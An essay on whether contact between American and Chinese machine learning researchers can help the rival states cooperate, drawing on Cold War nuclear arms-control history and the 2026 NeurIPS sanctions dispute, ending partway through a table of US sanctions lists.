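# Ties among machine learning researchers as a channel for cooperation between rival states

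## How contact between scientists could help rival states cooperate

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The United States and China lead the field, and both governments regard it as a source of military and economic power. Their researchers nonetheless attend the same conferences, write papers together, build on each other's published work and take jobs at each other's universities and companies. Each of these ties is a possible channel, meaning a route by which information, trust or shared concepts pass between the two states outside formal diplomacy.

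*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes plenty of joint work between American and Chinese academics, some between companies, and very little between the two states. Visa rules, sanctions and company secrecy are now weakening the ties between scientists. How much that matters for diplomacy depends on whether those ties ever helped it, which is harder to establish than either their defenders or their critics tend to assume.

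### How the field publishes and meets

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, whereas scientists in most other fields publish in journals and use conferences to discuss their work. They send complete papers to a handful of annual meetings, above all the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). An accepted paper counts towards jobs and promotion much as a journal article does in other fields. Machine learning also has journals, but some researchers now present their journal papers at the conferences to make them more visible. In its October newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) announced 88 such papers for its meeting.

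An author uploads a paper of at most nine pages, with all names removed, to a website called OpenReview. Other researchers score it, and the author answers their criticisms. An area chair, a volunteer who oversees a batch of papers, then weighs the scores and the replies. ICML may reject all the papers of a reviewer who neglects the job, and it gives the best quarter of reviewers free registration. The conferences need such measures because of their size. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the 2025 meeting had 20,518 reviewers and 21,575 submissions to its main track, up from 9,467 submissions in 2020. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions. For the 2026 meeting of ICLR, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews (ICLR, 2026).

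In all this reviewing, American and Chinese researchers assess each other's papers, but neither side sees the other's names. The process therefore probably does more to spread common standards of evidence than to help researchers get to know each other. They can do that at conferences, which have also grown. ICML (2026) counted 20,456 people in Seoul on the opening day of its July meeting, compared with 2,429 in Sydney in 2017. Two people who attend a conference of that size may well never speak. NeurIPS 2026, which runs from 6 to 13 December, divides its participants among Sydney, Atlanta and Paris.

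Before the conference, many authors post a preprint, a version of the paper that no reviewer has yet approved, where anyone can read it. The author rules of NeurIPS (2026) allow preprints that carry the authors' names, encourage authors to submit their code, and call for enough detail that others can reproduce the results. A researcher in Beijing can therefore learn what an American laboratory has published without a personal contact in the United States. Personal contact adds a sense of who is reliable and what worries them, as well as tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down and that people learn mainly by working together.

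Companies as well as universities publish many papers at these conferences. At ICLR 2026, Tsinghua University in Beijing had its name on 332 papers, and four Chinese companies, Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent, had 447 between them. These figures come from an analysis by Dmytro Lopushanskyy that appears in *AI研究格局巨變*, a report from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. Researchers who meet at the conferences therefore often work for competing firms and have trade secrets to keep as well as results to share.

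### How the American and Chinese communities grew together

The Chinese and American research communities have much of their training in common. Many Chinese students who went to the United States for doctorates stayed to work, and *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes American strength in AI as built on Chinese talent. Others took their training to China, and American companies followed them. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. Its founding director, Kai-Fu Lee, was a Taiwanese American with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University. Harry Shum, another of the laboratory's founders, and Hsiao-Wuen Hon, who later chaired Microsoft's research and development group for the region, also earned doctorates at Carnegie Mellon, and Raj Reddy advised all three.

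The laboratory, now called Microsoft Research Asia, hired hundreds of researchers. Bill Gates saw it as a way to tap China's "deep pool of intellectual talent" (Weise, 2024, *Microsoft debates what to do with AI lab in China*). It also trained interns, funded young scholars and helped Chinese universities design courses. By mid-2018 it had published more than 5,000 papers and had about 7,000 alumni, according to Microsoft Research's own anniversary account, *Growing a generation of computer scientists*. Some alumni rose to senior positions in Chinese technology. Ya-Qin Zhang, who once ran the laboratory, became president of the search company Baidu and later dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua. Zhang Hongjiang, a founding member, set up the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

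Researchers still move between the Chinese and American research communities. Tian Yonglong studied at Tsinghua, earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Google and OpenAI, and joined Tencent in 2026, according to The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencent's LLM team*. But the institutions that once made such moves easy are now in a more awkward position. Weise's article describes a debate inside Microsoft over what to do with its Beijing laboratory as relations between the two countries worsened. The company has since opened a sister laboratory in Singapore, and Microsoft Research's *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026) describes its first year.

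### The claim as a chain of four links

The belief that contact between scientists helps rival states cooperate is made up of four claims, though people usually state it as one: scientists talk, so governments get along better. Each claim can fail even if the ones before it hold.

1. Researchers from the two countries meet or work together.
2. The contact yields information about the other side, personal trust and shared technical concepts.
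3. Some of these researchers reach decision-makers at home.
4. Governments then do what they otherwise would not.

Publishing creates plenty of evidence that researchers meet. Papers list names and employers, conferences count attendees, and OpenReview profiles list past jobs. Bucknall and colleagues use such records to report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do.

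The records are much less useful for showing what the contact yields. A citation proves that someone read a paper, or at least its abstract, but it is not evidence of trust. Interviews would be better evidence if researchers described things they learned about the other country's laboratories that they could not have read, or a mistaken belief that a visit corrected. Shared concepts leave firmer evidence. For example, two groups that used to define a dangerous capability differently might start to use the same definition and test.

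Official appointments, advisory committee records, testimony and, decades later, archives can show that an expert had access to decision-makers. Committee membership proves only that the expert was present. To show influence, a historian would want a memo in which an official took up the expert's argument, preferably an argument the expert had heard at a meeting with the other side.

Changes in government behaviour are the hardest to show, because doing so requires judging what governments would have done anyway. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, where states endorse a common aim and pursue it in parallel, from a stronger form, collaboration, where they carry out joint work, such as testing a model together. Rivals have their own reasons for both, such as facing a danger that neither can manage alone, wanting to avoid accidental escalation, or needing to share costs. In the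 early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, because American safety also depended on Soviet warheads being secure. An agreement that follows years of scientific contact may therefore result only from this kind of self-interest.

Most of the available data on machine learning cover only whether researchers meet and work together. A fall in the number of joint papers is good evidence that researchers in the two states have less contact, but it does not by itself show that their governments have lost anything.

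### How expertise might reach a government

Political scientists have a theory for the later links, centred on the idea of an epistemic community. In *Introduction*, Haas (1992) defines this as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests for valid knowledge, and a policy project.

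In Haas's account, the process starts with uncertainty. Officials face a problem they do not understand, such as the thinning of the ozone layer, and do not know what their country's interest in it is. They turn to specialists, who either tell them what that interest is or point out the features of the problem from which they can work it out. If specialists in several countries share an understanding, their governments may arrive at compatible policies, and the institutions they build can outlast the balance of power that first allowed them. Haas says officials want experts to explain how a physical or social process works, not to guess at another state's intentions. His account therefore covers the shared technical concepts in the chain but not trust or knowledge of the other side, which must contribute to cooperation in some other way.

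A Track II dialogue is an organised, unofficial series of talks between non-officials of different states on matters their governments may later negotiate. Joseph Montville coined the name in 1981, while at the US State Department, to distinguish unofficial contacts from the official "track one". The organisers can choose participants whom ministers listen to, so a dialogue of twenty people may convey more to governments than a conference of twenty thousand. Several Track II dialogues on AI already exist.

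The studies in Haas's volume were meant to establish how often contact between scientists helps states cooperate. They compared policymakers' beliefs over time, and compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where none was. That is the right design, but few researchers have followed it through. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most later research looked narrowly at groups of scientists, one case at a time. Such case studies cannot give a success rate, because scholars are more likely to write about a treaty that experts helped to bring about than about a decade of friendly meetings that led to nothing.

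### What observers expect from contact

Defenders of these ties expect them to make rival states more restrained. Researchers who know their counterparts can tell their own government which fears about the rival are exaggerated and which dangers the rival's experts also take seriously. Most defenders take as their model the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. If they are right, ideas should appear in researchers' conversations before they appear in official texts, and it should be possible to identify the people who carried them from one to the other.

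Critics expect contact mainly to speed up a competitor. The Dispatch's *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes growing scrutiny of Microsoft's record in Beijing on national security grounds. Bucknall and colleagues point out that even joint work on safety can help a rival. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, began as a safety technique but also made models perform better. Cooperation can also expose sensitive information or let a partner plant a backdoor in shared software.

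One well-documented case supports arguments on both sides. In MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019), Matt Sheehan traced the history of a 2015 paper from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory that introduced ResNet, a way to build neural networks with many more layers than before. The paper became the most cited in any academic field over the next few years. Its four researchers, who had all studied at Chinese universities, put it online as soon as the method had won a major image-recognition contest, and Microsoft's competitors quickly adopted the method. All four researchers later left Microsoft. Kaiming He went to Facebook in California, two others joined Megvii, a Chinese company that sells surveillance technology, and the fourth co-founded a self-driving car company in Beijing.

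Sheehan could not say whether closing the laboratory in, say, 2012 would have served the United States better. The team might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, to Baidu, or to a military-linked institute that published nothing. He was more confident that China's AI industry would have risen significantly later if the laboratory had never existed.

The usual reply to the critics is that a break would not cut China off, because the leading results are online for everyone. *AI's Regulatory Future* (Welch and Schneider, 2023) features this reply prominently in its interview with Sheehan and his Carnegie Endowment colleague Hadrien Pouget. The reply is sound for published results, but it does not apply to the training of people, which is where the Beijing laboratory made its difference. The critics' case is therefore stronger against shared laboratories and long apprenticeships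 than against conferences. But years of working side by side are also the most likely source of trust, so keeping only the harmless ties would probably mean less of it.

A more sceptical view is that contact between scientists follows political relations and does not shape them. Haas himself accepted that how far states act on experts' preferences depends strongly on the distribution of power between them. John Ikenberry, a contributor to Haas's volume, studied the economists behind the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War and concluded that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. Some machine learning researchers describe their own position similarly. Mengye Ren of New York University, who was communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China in 2026 that individuals and even organisations are "at the mercy of international politics and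 governments". He added that colleagues now worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

On this view, ties between scientists should weaken after governments fall out, and agreements should come when leaders want them, regardless of how many scientists have met. But the order of events alone cannot show whether this view is right. A thaw between two governments can produce both joint conferences and treaties, and the conferences will often come first because they take less time to arrange.

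## How scientists' contacts shaped nuclear arms control

Historians of nuclear arms control can draw on diaries, letters and archives that record who told whom what. These records show several cases in which scientists' ideas reached officials, and how closely governments supervised the conversations.

### Pugwash and the limits on missile defence

The Pugwash conferences began in 1957. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes them as a rare channel between the blocs that later became a forum for unofficial nuclear diplomacy. Heads of state sent the conferences messages of support in the 1960s, and in 1995 Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, its long-serving secretary general.

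The Pugwash conferences' best-known claim to influence concerns defences against nuclear missiles. The Soviet government at first wanted to limit offensive weapons but not defences. At Pugwash and in smaller groups, American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Each superpower held back from attacking because the other could strike back. If one built a system that might stop the retaliation, the other would add missiles to overwhelm it. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited defences on both sides.

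Some of these scientists were close to the negotiators. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who led one of the groups that met Soviet scientists, was a friend of Henry Kissinger. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019) describes how Doty also led a circle of scientists who informally advised Kissinger while he negotiated the treaty. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes a September 1972 memorandum from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leader of the Soviet Pugwash group. According to the memorandum, Pugwash participants "can unofficially inform those government bodies" that handle the same problems officially. Millionshchikov listed six agreements that he thought had come out of Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

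The memorandum is good evidence that Soviet scientists passed on what they heard, but weaker evidence that this changed officials' minds, since Millionshchikov was reporting on the achievements of his own movement. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, also credited Doty's group with helping to persuade the Soviets, but he did so in 1988, while trying to interest Chinese scientists in a similar dialogue.

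### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. American opponents of a wider ban claimed that the Soviet Union could shrink the seismic signal of an explosion 300-fold by setting it off in a huge, deep cavern. Soviet leaders distrusted American demands for inspections on Soviet soil. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes how scientists worked on both problems. All three authors took part. Frank von Hippel chaired the Federation of American Scientists, Roald Sagdeev directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, and Thomas Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group.

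The scientists' most important ally was Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In December 1984 the Communist Party's Central Committee invited him to accompany Mikhail Gorbachev on a trip to Britain, and he became a close adviser to Gorbachev, who took power the following March. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet underground nuclear tests, but Ronald Reagan had no interest in joining him. Two months later, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, with private money and without anyone's permission.

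At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Cochran proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy jointly run seismic stations around the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, and the American test site in Nevada. Velikhov consulted his colleagues, sought government approval over a weekend, and signed. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July.

They brought instruments that recorded higher frequencies than earthquake studies normally use, because small explosions are easier to pick out at those frequencies. In September 1979, a Norwegian array had recorded a distant earthquake at lower frequencies and a Soviet test of only half a kiloton at higher ones. The team set up three stations and put the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. Chemical explosions nearby showed how well the rock carried seismic waves. Soviet seismologists made the return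 visit to Nevada two years later.

The Soviet Union was observing its own moratorium in 1986, so the stations had no Soviet tests to detect that year. Their main effect was political, because the Soviet government had let foreigners put instruments near a nuclear weapons site. Christopher Paine, a congressional staffer who had attended the Moscow workshop, worked with Representative Edward Markey on a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The House of Representatives passed it in August 1986. The Senate did not back a moratorium until 1992. That October, George H. W. Bush signed a law that imposed one and required negotiations on a complete ban, and governments concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The United States has not ratified the treaty, and it is not in force.

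The link from scientists' contacts to policy is unusually complete on the American side, because the same person attended the workshop and worked on the legislation. On the Soviet side, the stations cannot have caused the moratorium, which came first, but they may have made it easier to accept foreign inspectors later.

At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, that his country dilute the highly enriched uranium in its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Mikhailov liked the idea, and officials in the Clinton administration later took it up. Between 1993 and 2013, according to von Hippel and colleagues, uranium from about 20,000 warheads supplied around half the fuel for American nuclear power stations. The sales brought in roughly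 $17 billion. Mikhailov's country was entering a deep depression and had strong reasons to want such a deal, but someone still had to think of it and propose it to the right official.

### Talks with Chinese weapons scientists

China stayed outside these arrangements for longer. In 1963 Premier Zhou Enlai asked Zhu Guangya to assess the new test ban. Zhu, a physicist with a doctorate from the University of Michigan who organised China's bomb project, called it "a big scam" to keep China from getting nuclear weapons. In 1986, under international pressure, Deng Xiaoping overruled the managers of the weapons programme and ended Chinese tests in the atmosphere. According to Wang, Zhu and his colleagues learned from this that world politics could suddenly change their work and that they needed to anticipate such changes.

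Panofsky chaired an arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that already met with Soviet scientists, and he was also China's official adviser on building a particle collider in Beijing. On 23 May 1988, he met in Beijing with about thirty Chinese scientists and analysts, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. The only other American present was an undergraduate he had recruited to take notes.

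Zhu did not come. Panofsky's friend T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate, arranged a lunch for Panofsky and Zhu. Lee and Zhu had gone to the United States in the same small group of students in 1946. Lee also wrote to a Chinese marshal with influence over nuclear policy to vouch for Panofsky's goodwill. Zhu promised to do his best, and a first formal meeting followed in October.

Both governments were involved in that meeting. The American delegation consulted the State Department before it left, and Zhu obtained clearance from the Central Military Commission, China's highest military command. Hu Side, one of the Chinese participants, later recalled that they reported to Zhu every night and that Zhu suggested which questions to ask and which opinions to express. The nightly reports limited what the Chinese scientists could say, but they also brought American views directly to Zhu,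 who ran much of the weapons complex.

The talks lapsed after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989 and resumed in California in 1991. Zhu, who attended this time, told the Americans that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons. He set up a permanent Chinese group for the dialogue and had students trained in the physics of arms control. In 2008 the American and Chinese groups published a glossary of nuclear security terms in both languages.

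It is less certain that the talks changed Chinese policy. Panofsky believed they had probably helped persuade China to stop defending "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as blasts for excavation, and so to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. But according to Medeiros (2001), the United States and China still disagreed about an exception for such explosions when the test ban negotiations opened in 1994. He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had argued with Panofsky over the issue, changed his mind, but he said he was convinced by the pollution, not by Panofsky.

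Knowing what other countries planned sometimes encouraged weapons development as well as restraint. When the United States moved towards a complete test ban in 1992, Zhu and others persuaded the Chinese government to speed up its remaining tests, which helped it perfect a neutron bomb and smaller warheads. China announced a testing moratorium on 29 July 1996, hours after its last test.

### The laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report

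In July 1994 a State Department official, Robert Einhorn, asked the Department of Energy to have its weapons laboratories work with their Chinese counterparts. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) is an insider's account of the resulting exchanges by a project manager at Sandia National Laboratories. Both sides called the exchanges unofficial, and no officials took part, but a committee from six American agencies and offices set policy for them and reviewed the results. Each side contributed in kind, and no American money went to China.

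The largest project, planned for July 1998 near Beijing, was a demonstration of ways to guard and track nuclear material. The Chinese supplied the building, the material and the equipment for measuring it, and the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. In August 1997, eighteen Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours to a workshop on export controls, where American scientists explained how they helped their government decide which technologies to restrict. One Chinese representative concluded that his institute should do the same in China, because "the government has to listen to us".

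Other proposals failed. In 1996 the Americans suggested jointly analysing seismic data from mines to help tell mining blasts from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests declined because it feared revealing the size of past explosions. It had reason to be cautious. *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* (Pan, 2026) describes how a Chinese physicist had arranged for American scientists and intelligence staff to visit nearly all of China's weapons facilities, including the Lop Nur test site. What they learned about the tunnels there later let the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely.

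Congress worried that contacts between American and Chinese scientists helped China obtain weapons secrets. On 25 May 1999 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, according to *China*, a Congressional Research Service report on the suspected thefts. The committee argued that laboratory visits gave Chinese scientists chances to meet American weapons designers outside official sessions and made those designers easier to target. It also complained that the government had never properly weighed the visits' risks against their benefits.

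Di Capua replied in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (1999) that the laboratories had recognised the danger from the beginning and had taken precautions that the committee did not discuss. He worked on arms control at one of the accused laboratories, so he was hardly neutral, but he identified a real gap in the committee's argument, because proof that warhead designs were stolen would not show that they leaked through the exchanges. He also called the suspension of the programme a setback that came just as its benefits were beginning.

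The exchanges ended that year. The FBI's espionage case against Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born physicist at Los Alamos, collapsed in 2000, but the laboratories did not resume the exchanges. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the physicist Hui Zhang was still calling for their return, starting with less sensitive work. Some cooperation did resume under Barack Obama, and in 2017 a joint project removed enriched nuclear fuel from Ghana. Before agreeing to anything broader, Beijing wanted an apology for the Cox Report and an acknowledgement that the earlier cooperation had been legal, but Congress refused.

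### What access to a government is worth

The two superpowers acted on scientists' proposals at very different speeds. Velikhov could approve foreign seismic stations after a weekend, while American supporters of a test moratorium spent six years winning over the Senate. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell, attributes such differences to the structure of each state. The Soviet system was closed, so few people could introduce new ideas, but an idea from a scientist the leader trusted could become policy without much further argument. Soviet leaders also respected scientists enough to listen to them. In the United States, scientists have many ways to reach policymakers, but so do other groups, and an idea needs a coalition behind it.

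In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista (1999) drew on Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers from both sides. He concluded that scientists and other activists working across borders were at times crucial to Soviet decisions on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. They supplied a closed society with information and ideas, which strengthened officials who wanted a moderate response against those who wanted a hard line.

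The opening of the Soviet system tested this argument, because many of the same people kept promoting the same policies in a different kind of state. Evangelista had found in an earlier article, *The paradox of state strength* (1995), that after 1989 they became freer to promote disarmament but less effective at getting it adopted. That fits his theory, although a state in economic collapse might have neglected their advice anyway.

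Thomas Risse-Kappen, another political scientist, reached a similar view by comparing countries. Western and Soviet advocates of a less confrontational security policy were active in the Soviet Union, Germany and the United States, but were much more successful in some than in others. He attributed the difference to domestic institutions, because advocates need access to a political system and then enough allies inside it to win.

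In *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler (1992) focuses more on where the ideas came from. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to rely on theories and models, rather than experience, to judge what might start or limit one. Adler argues that a community of American experts produced these theories and models and so helped create a shared international understanding of arms control. The argument about missile defence, for example, was reasoning about a war that had not happened, and Soviet officials could check it for themselves once they had heard it.

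### Whether leaders needed the scientists

Even if most of these facts are right, scientists' contacts may not have shaped arms control. Leaders may have wanted agreements for their own reasons and used scientists to explore them at little political risk, or to provide cover for decisions already made. Evangelista himself lists other influences: the superpowers' rough parity in nuclear weapons, the heavy burden of the arms race on the smaller Soviet economy, Soviet leaders' memories of the Second World War, and American protesters' pressure for restraint.

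Soviet leaders had a choice about missile defense, and scientists who had talked at length with American physicists helped make the case for one side. One of the bosses of the Soviet missile industry had proposed putting interceptors in orbit, much as Reagan later did. Sagdeev's committee of scientists recommended cheap countermeasures instead. A popular American account holds that Reagan's military spending drove the Soviet Union toward bankruptcy and left Gorbachev no choice. Abrams (2001), in a review of *Unarmed Forces*, dismisses that account as conservative mythology. Even if it were true, a shortage of money would better explain why Moscow wanted relief than what Moscow did.

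The evidence that scientists' contacts mattered is weaker for the 1963 test ban. Historians generally credit the treaty to John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, who rethought the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis. Scientists from both sides had held official technical talks in Geneva a few years earlier. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who led the American delegation at one round, thought the attempt to separate science from politics had failed. Whenever the delegations disagreed, Soviet scientists found that a ban would be easier to verify than the Americans thought, which was the conclusion their government wanted. Yet Panofsky believed that the treaty's ban on tests in space relied heavily on those talks.

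It remains unclear how much scientists' contacts shaped arms control. Kraft and colleagues note that governments still keep many of the relevant papers secret and that informal diplomacy is inherently hard to assess. Some critics saw Western arms control campaigners as unwitting tools of Soviet policy. Soviet attempts to steer the debate are well documented, but their effect on policy is far from clear for the same reasons. Chinese records are even less accessible. On the available evidence, scientists probably influenced the content of agreements, and whether officials thought them workable, more than the decision to seek them.

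### Where machine learning differs

Nuclear experts mostly worked for governments or advised them. Zhu helped run a weapons programme, every member of his group was a government employee, and Panofsky's committee included former presidential advisers and a former head of the US Air Force. Many machine learning researchers work for companies, so a researcher who learns something important from a Chinese colleague may have to report it to an employer that is trying to launch a product before any official hears of it. Companies can partly make up for this because they can adopt a safety test without waiting for a treaty.

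AI is also a commercial technology. Gorbachev could halt nuclear tests by decree because only the state carried them out and nobody sold the results. A limit on training AI models would cost companies revenue and deprive customers of products they want. If Evangelista is right that American scientists compete with other groups for the government's attention, those who favour such a limit would be competing with some very well-funded groups.

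The amount of contact also matters. Evangelista points out that private contact between Americans and Soviets was rare, whereas Americans and Chinese have so much contact that meetings of arms control scientists are no longer special. This must be even more true of machine learning, where conferences are so large that an official has little reason to ask what one participant heard. The International Dialogues on AI Safety and similar meetings try to avoid this problem by bringing together small groups of senior people. Evangelista leaves open whether scientists have privileged access to China's leaders today, and whether those leaders could act on the scientists' advice if the security services objected.

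Adler's point applies better to AI. Leaders have never experienced a catastrophe caused by highly advanced AI, just as their predecessors had never experienced a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, so they depend on experts to tell them what might go wrong.

Panofsky's ties with China began in research, as machine learning researchers' ties did. Chinese scientists trusted him because he had helped them build a collider, and with Lee's help he used that trust to work on arms control. A well-placed machine learning researcher could try the same, but the research itself would be riskier to share. Particle physics was fairly safe to share because a collider is not a weapon, while researchers who work together to make AI models more capable are sharing the technology over which their governments compete.

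## Shared conferences and the 2026 dispute over sanctions at NeurIPS

To present at NeurIPS, a Chinese machine learning researcher needs an accepted paper, a ticket and a visa, but not the military clearance required of the Chinese weapons scientists who met Panofsky's delegation. However, the Californian nonprofit foundation that runs the conference has to obey American sanctions law. In March 2026 it published a rule that seemed to shut out some of China's best-known technology companies. Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott, and the foundation apologised four days after publishing the rule.

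### What researchers get from a shared conference

American and Chinese researchers who submit papers to NeurIPS already work under one written standard of conduct. They must fill in a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society, and follow a code of ethics. The conference refuses research whose main purpose is to make weapons deadlier, and it asks authors to add safeguards when they release a model that people could easily misuse. It can reject all the papers of anyone who secretly arranges favourable reviews, and may report that person to other conferences and to their employer. Authors have to accept these rules to publish, so their acceptance is weak evidence of shared beliefs.

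Organisers, unlike authors and their reviewers, know who they are dealing with. NeurIPS (2026) lists a tutorial chair from Peking University and a track chair from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, on the same committee as people from Harvard and Google DeepMind. Planning a meeting together for months probably teaches them more about each other than a poster session would. The Chinese institutions' influence does not extend to the NeurIPS foundation. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis on the blog yage.ai, found nobody from a mainland Chinese institution on the public list of its 2025 board.

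At the meeting, a researcher can ask an author about failed experiments that never reached the paper. Companies also come to hire, which Reuters describes as one of the conference's main uses. Smaller groups meet in workshops, which usually last a day and cover a single subject. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for this year. For people who work on AI safety, workshops are probably the most useful part of the conference, because they bring together people working on the same problem, including some who knew each other only from their papers.

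Reviewing and publication already happen online, and researchers who don't attend in person can watch recorded talks and join scheduled workshop discussions by video. They mostly miss the chance meetings, dinners and informal job interviews, and few people will say something delicate on a call that somebody may be recording. A Chinese author who gets a paper accepted but cannot travel therefore still gets credit for publishing, but misses most of the contact that might build trust.

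Attendance figures give only indirect support for this, because they don't measure what researchers learn at the conference. According to a NeurIPS fact sheet, 22,823 people registered for the online meeting in 2020, compared with 13,000 for Vancouver the year before, so going online let in many who would not otherwise have come. But in 2025, when people could choose between attending online and in person, only 2,366 of about 26,400 registered for the online version. Researchers evidently think the trip is worth what they or their employers pay for it.

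### From the handbook to the apology

On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS published its handbook for authors and reviewers. In a new passage, it said that American law barred the foundation from providing services, including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, and that it was therefore "unable to accept or publish submissions from these institutions". Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the conference had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions. In earlier years it had usually handled the issue case by case, after accepting a paper, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, which relayed Caixin's reporting.

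The passage linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions. The tool searches several lists at once. An author who followed the link could find Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference, and the chipmaker SMIC, and reasonably conclude that NeurIPS would no longer accept papers from either company.

On Wednesday 25 March, the China Computer Federation (CCF), the main Chinese society for computer scientists, called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting to NeurIPS and working for it. The CCF would remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences and journals if the conference did not correct the rule, 环球网's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* reported. Chinese universities use the catalogue to judge researchers' work, so the threat affected careers as well as reputations.

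On Thursday, the Chinese Association of Automation and the China Society of Image and Graphics issued similar statements, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. The Association also announced plans to drop NeurIPS from its own list. Some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee the reviewing, as did people with no connection to the sanctioned companies. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not referee any papers that year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. NeurIPS posted its first reply on Thursday, which was vague and did not include an apology.

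On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientific societies, announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer fund scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026. It would instead spend the money on conferences in China, or on foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars. CAST also barred researchers applying for its own projects from citing papers from the 2026 meeting as "representative achievements", the selected works that support an application.

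NeurIPS apologised the same day. It said that its handbook had linked to a tool covering many more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. Its revised rule, on a page called *Institutional Eligibility*, bars organisations on the SDN list and anyone NeurIPS reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with them. NeurIPS promises to consider submissions from "Non-SDN" institutions, those on OFAC's other lists. The correction mistakenly places OFAC in the State Department.

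How much the boycott contributed to the reversal is uncertain, but the societies did have leverage. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed all the papers accepted for the 2025 meeting and found that Beijing and Shanghai, along with San Francisco, increasingly shape leading research. The Wire China reported that, in their group's data, China had more papers than the United States and Tsinghua University was the largest contributor, ahead of Google. Chinese reviewers would also have been hard to replace at short notice, though losing them would have hurt somewhat less if Chinese authors had left too, because there would have been fewer papers to review.

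But foreign researchers also objected, and if NeurIPS had only linked to the wrong page, it might have corrected the mistake in four days even without the boycott. The boycott probably explains the speed and tone of the apology better than it explains the new rule. NeurIPS dropped only restrictions that the law had never required, and kept the ban on organisations on the SDN list.

### What American law requires of a conference

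The US government keeps several lists of foreign organisations, and an organisation's treatment depends on which one it is on.

| List | Department | Main restriction | Effect on a conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list | Treasury | US persons must freeze the organisation's assets and may not deal with it or provide it with services | NeurIPS refuses its papers |
| Non-SDN list of Chinese military-industrial companies | Treasury | US persons may not trade the companies' publicly listed securities | None on reviewing or publishing |
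| Entity List | Commerce | Exporters need a licence to supply controlled technology | Ordinary review and publication may continue |

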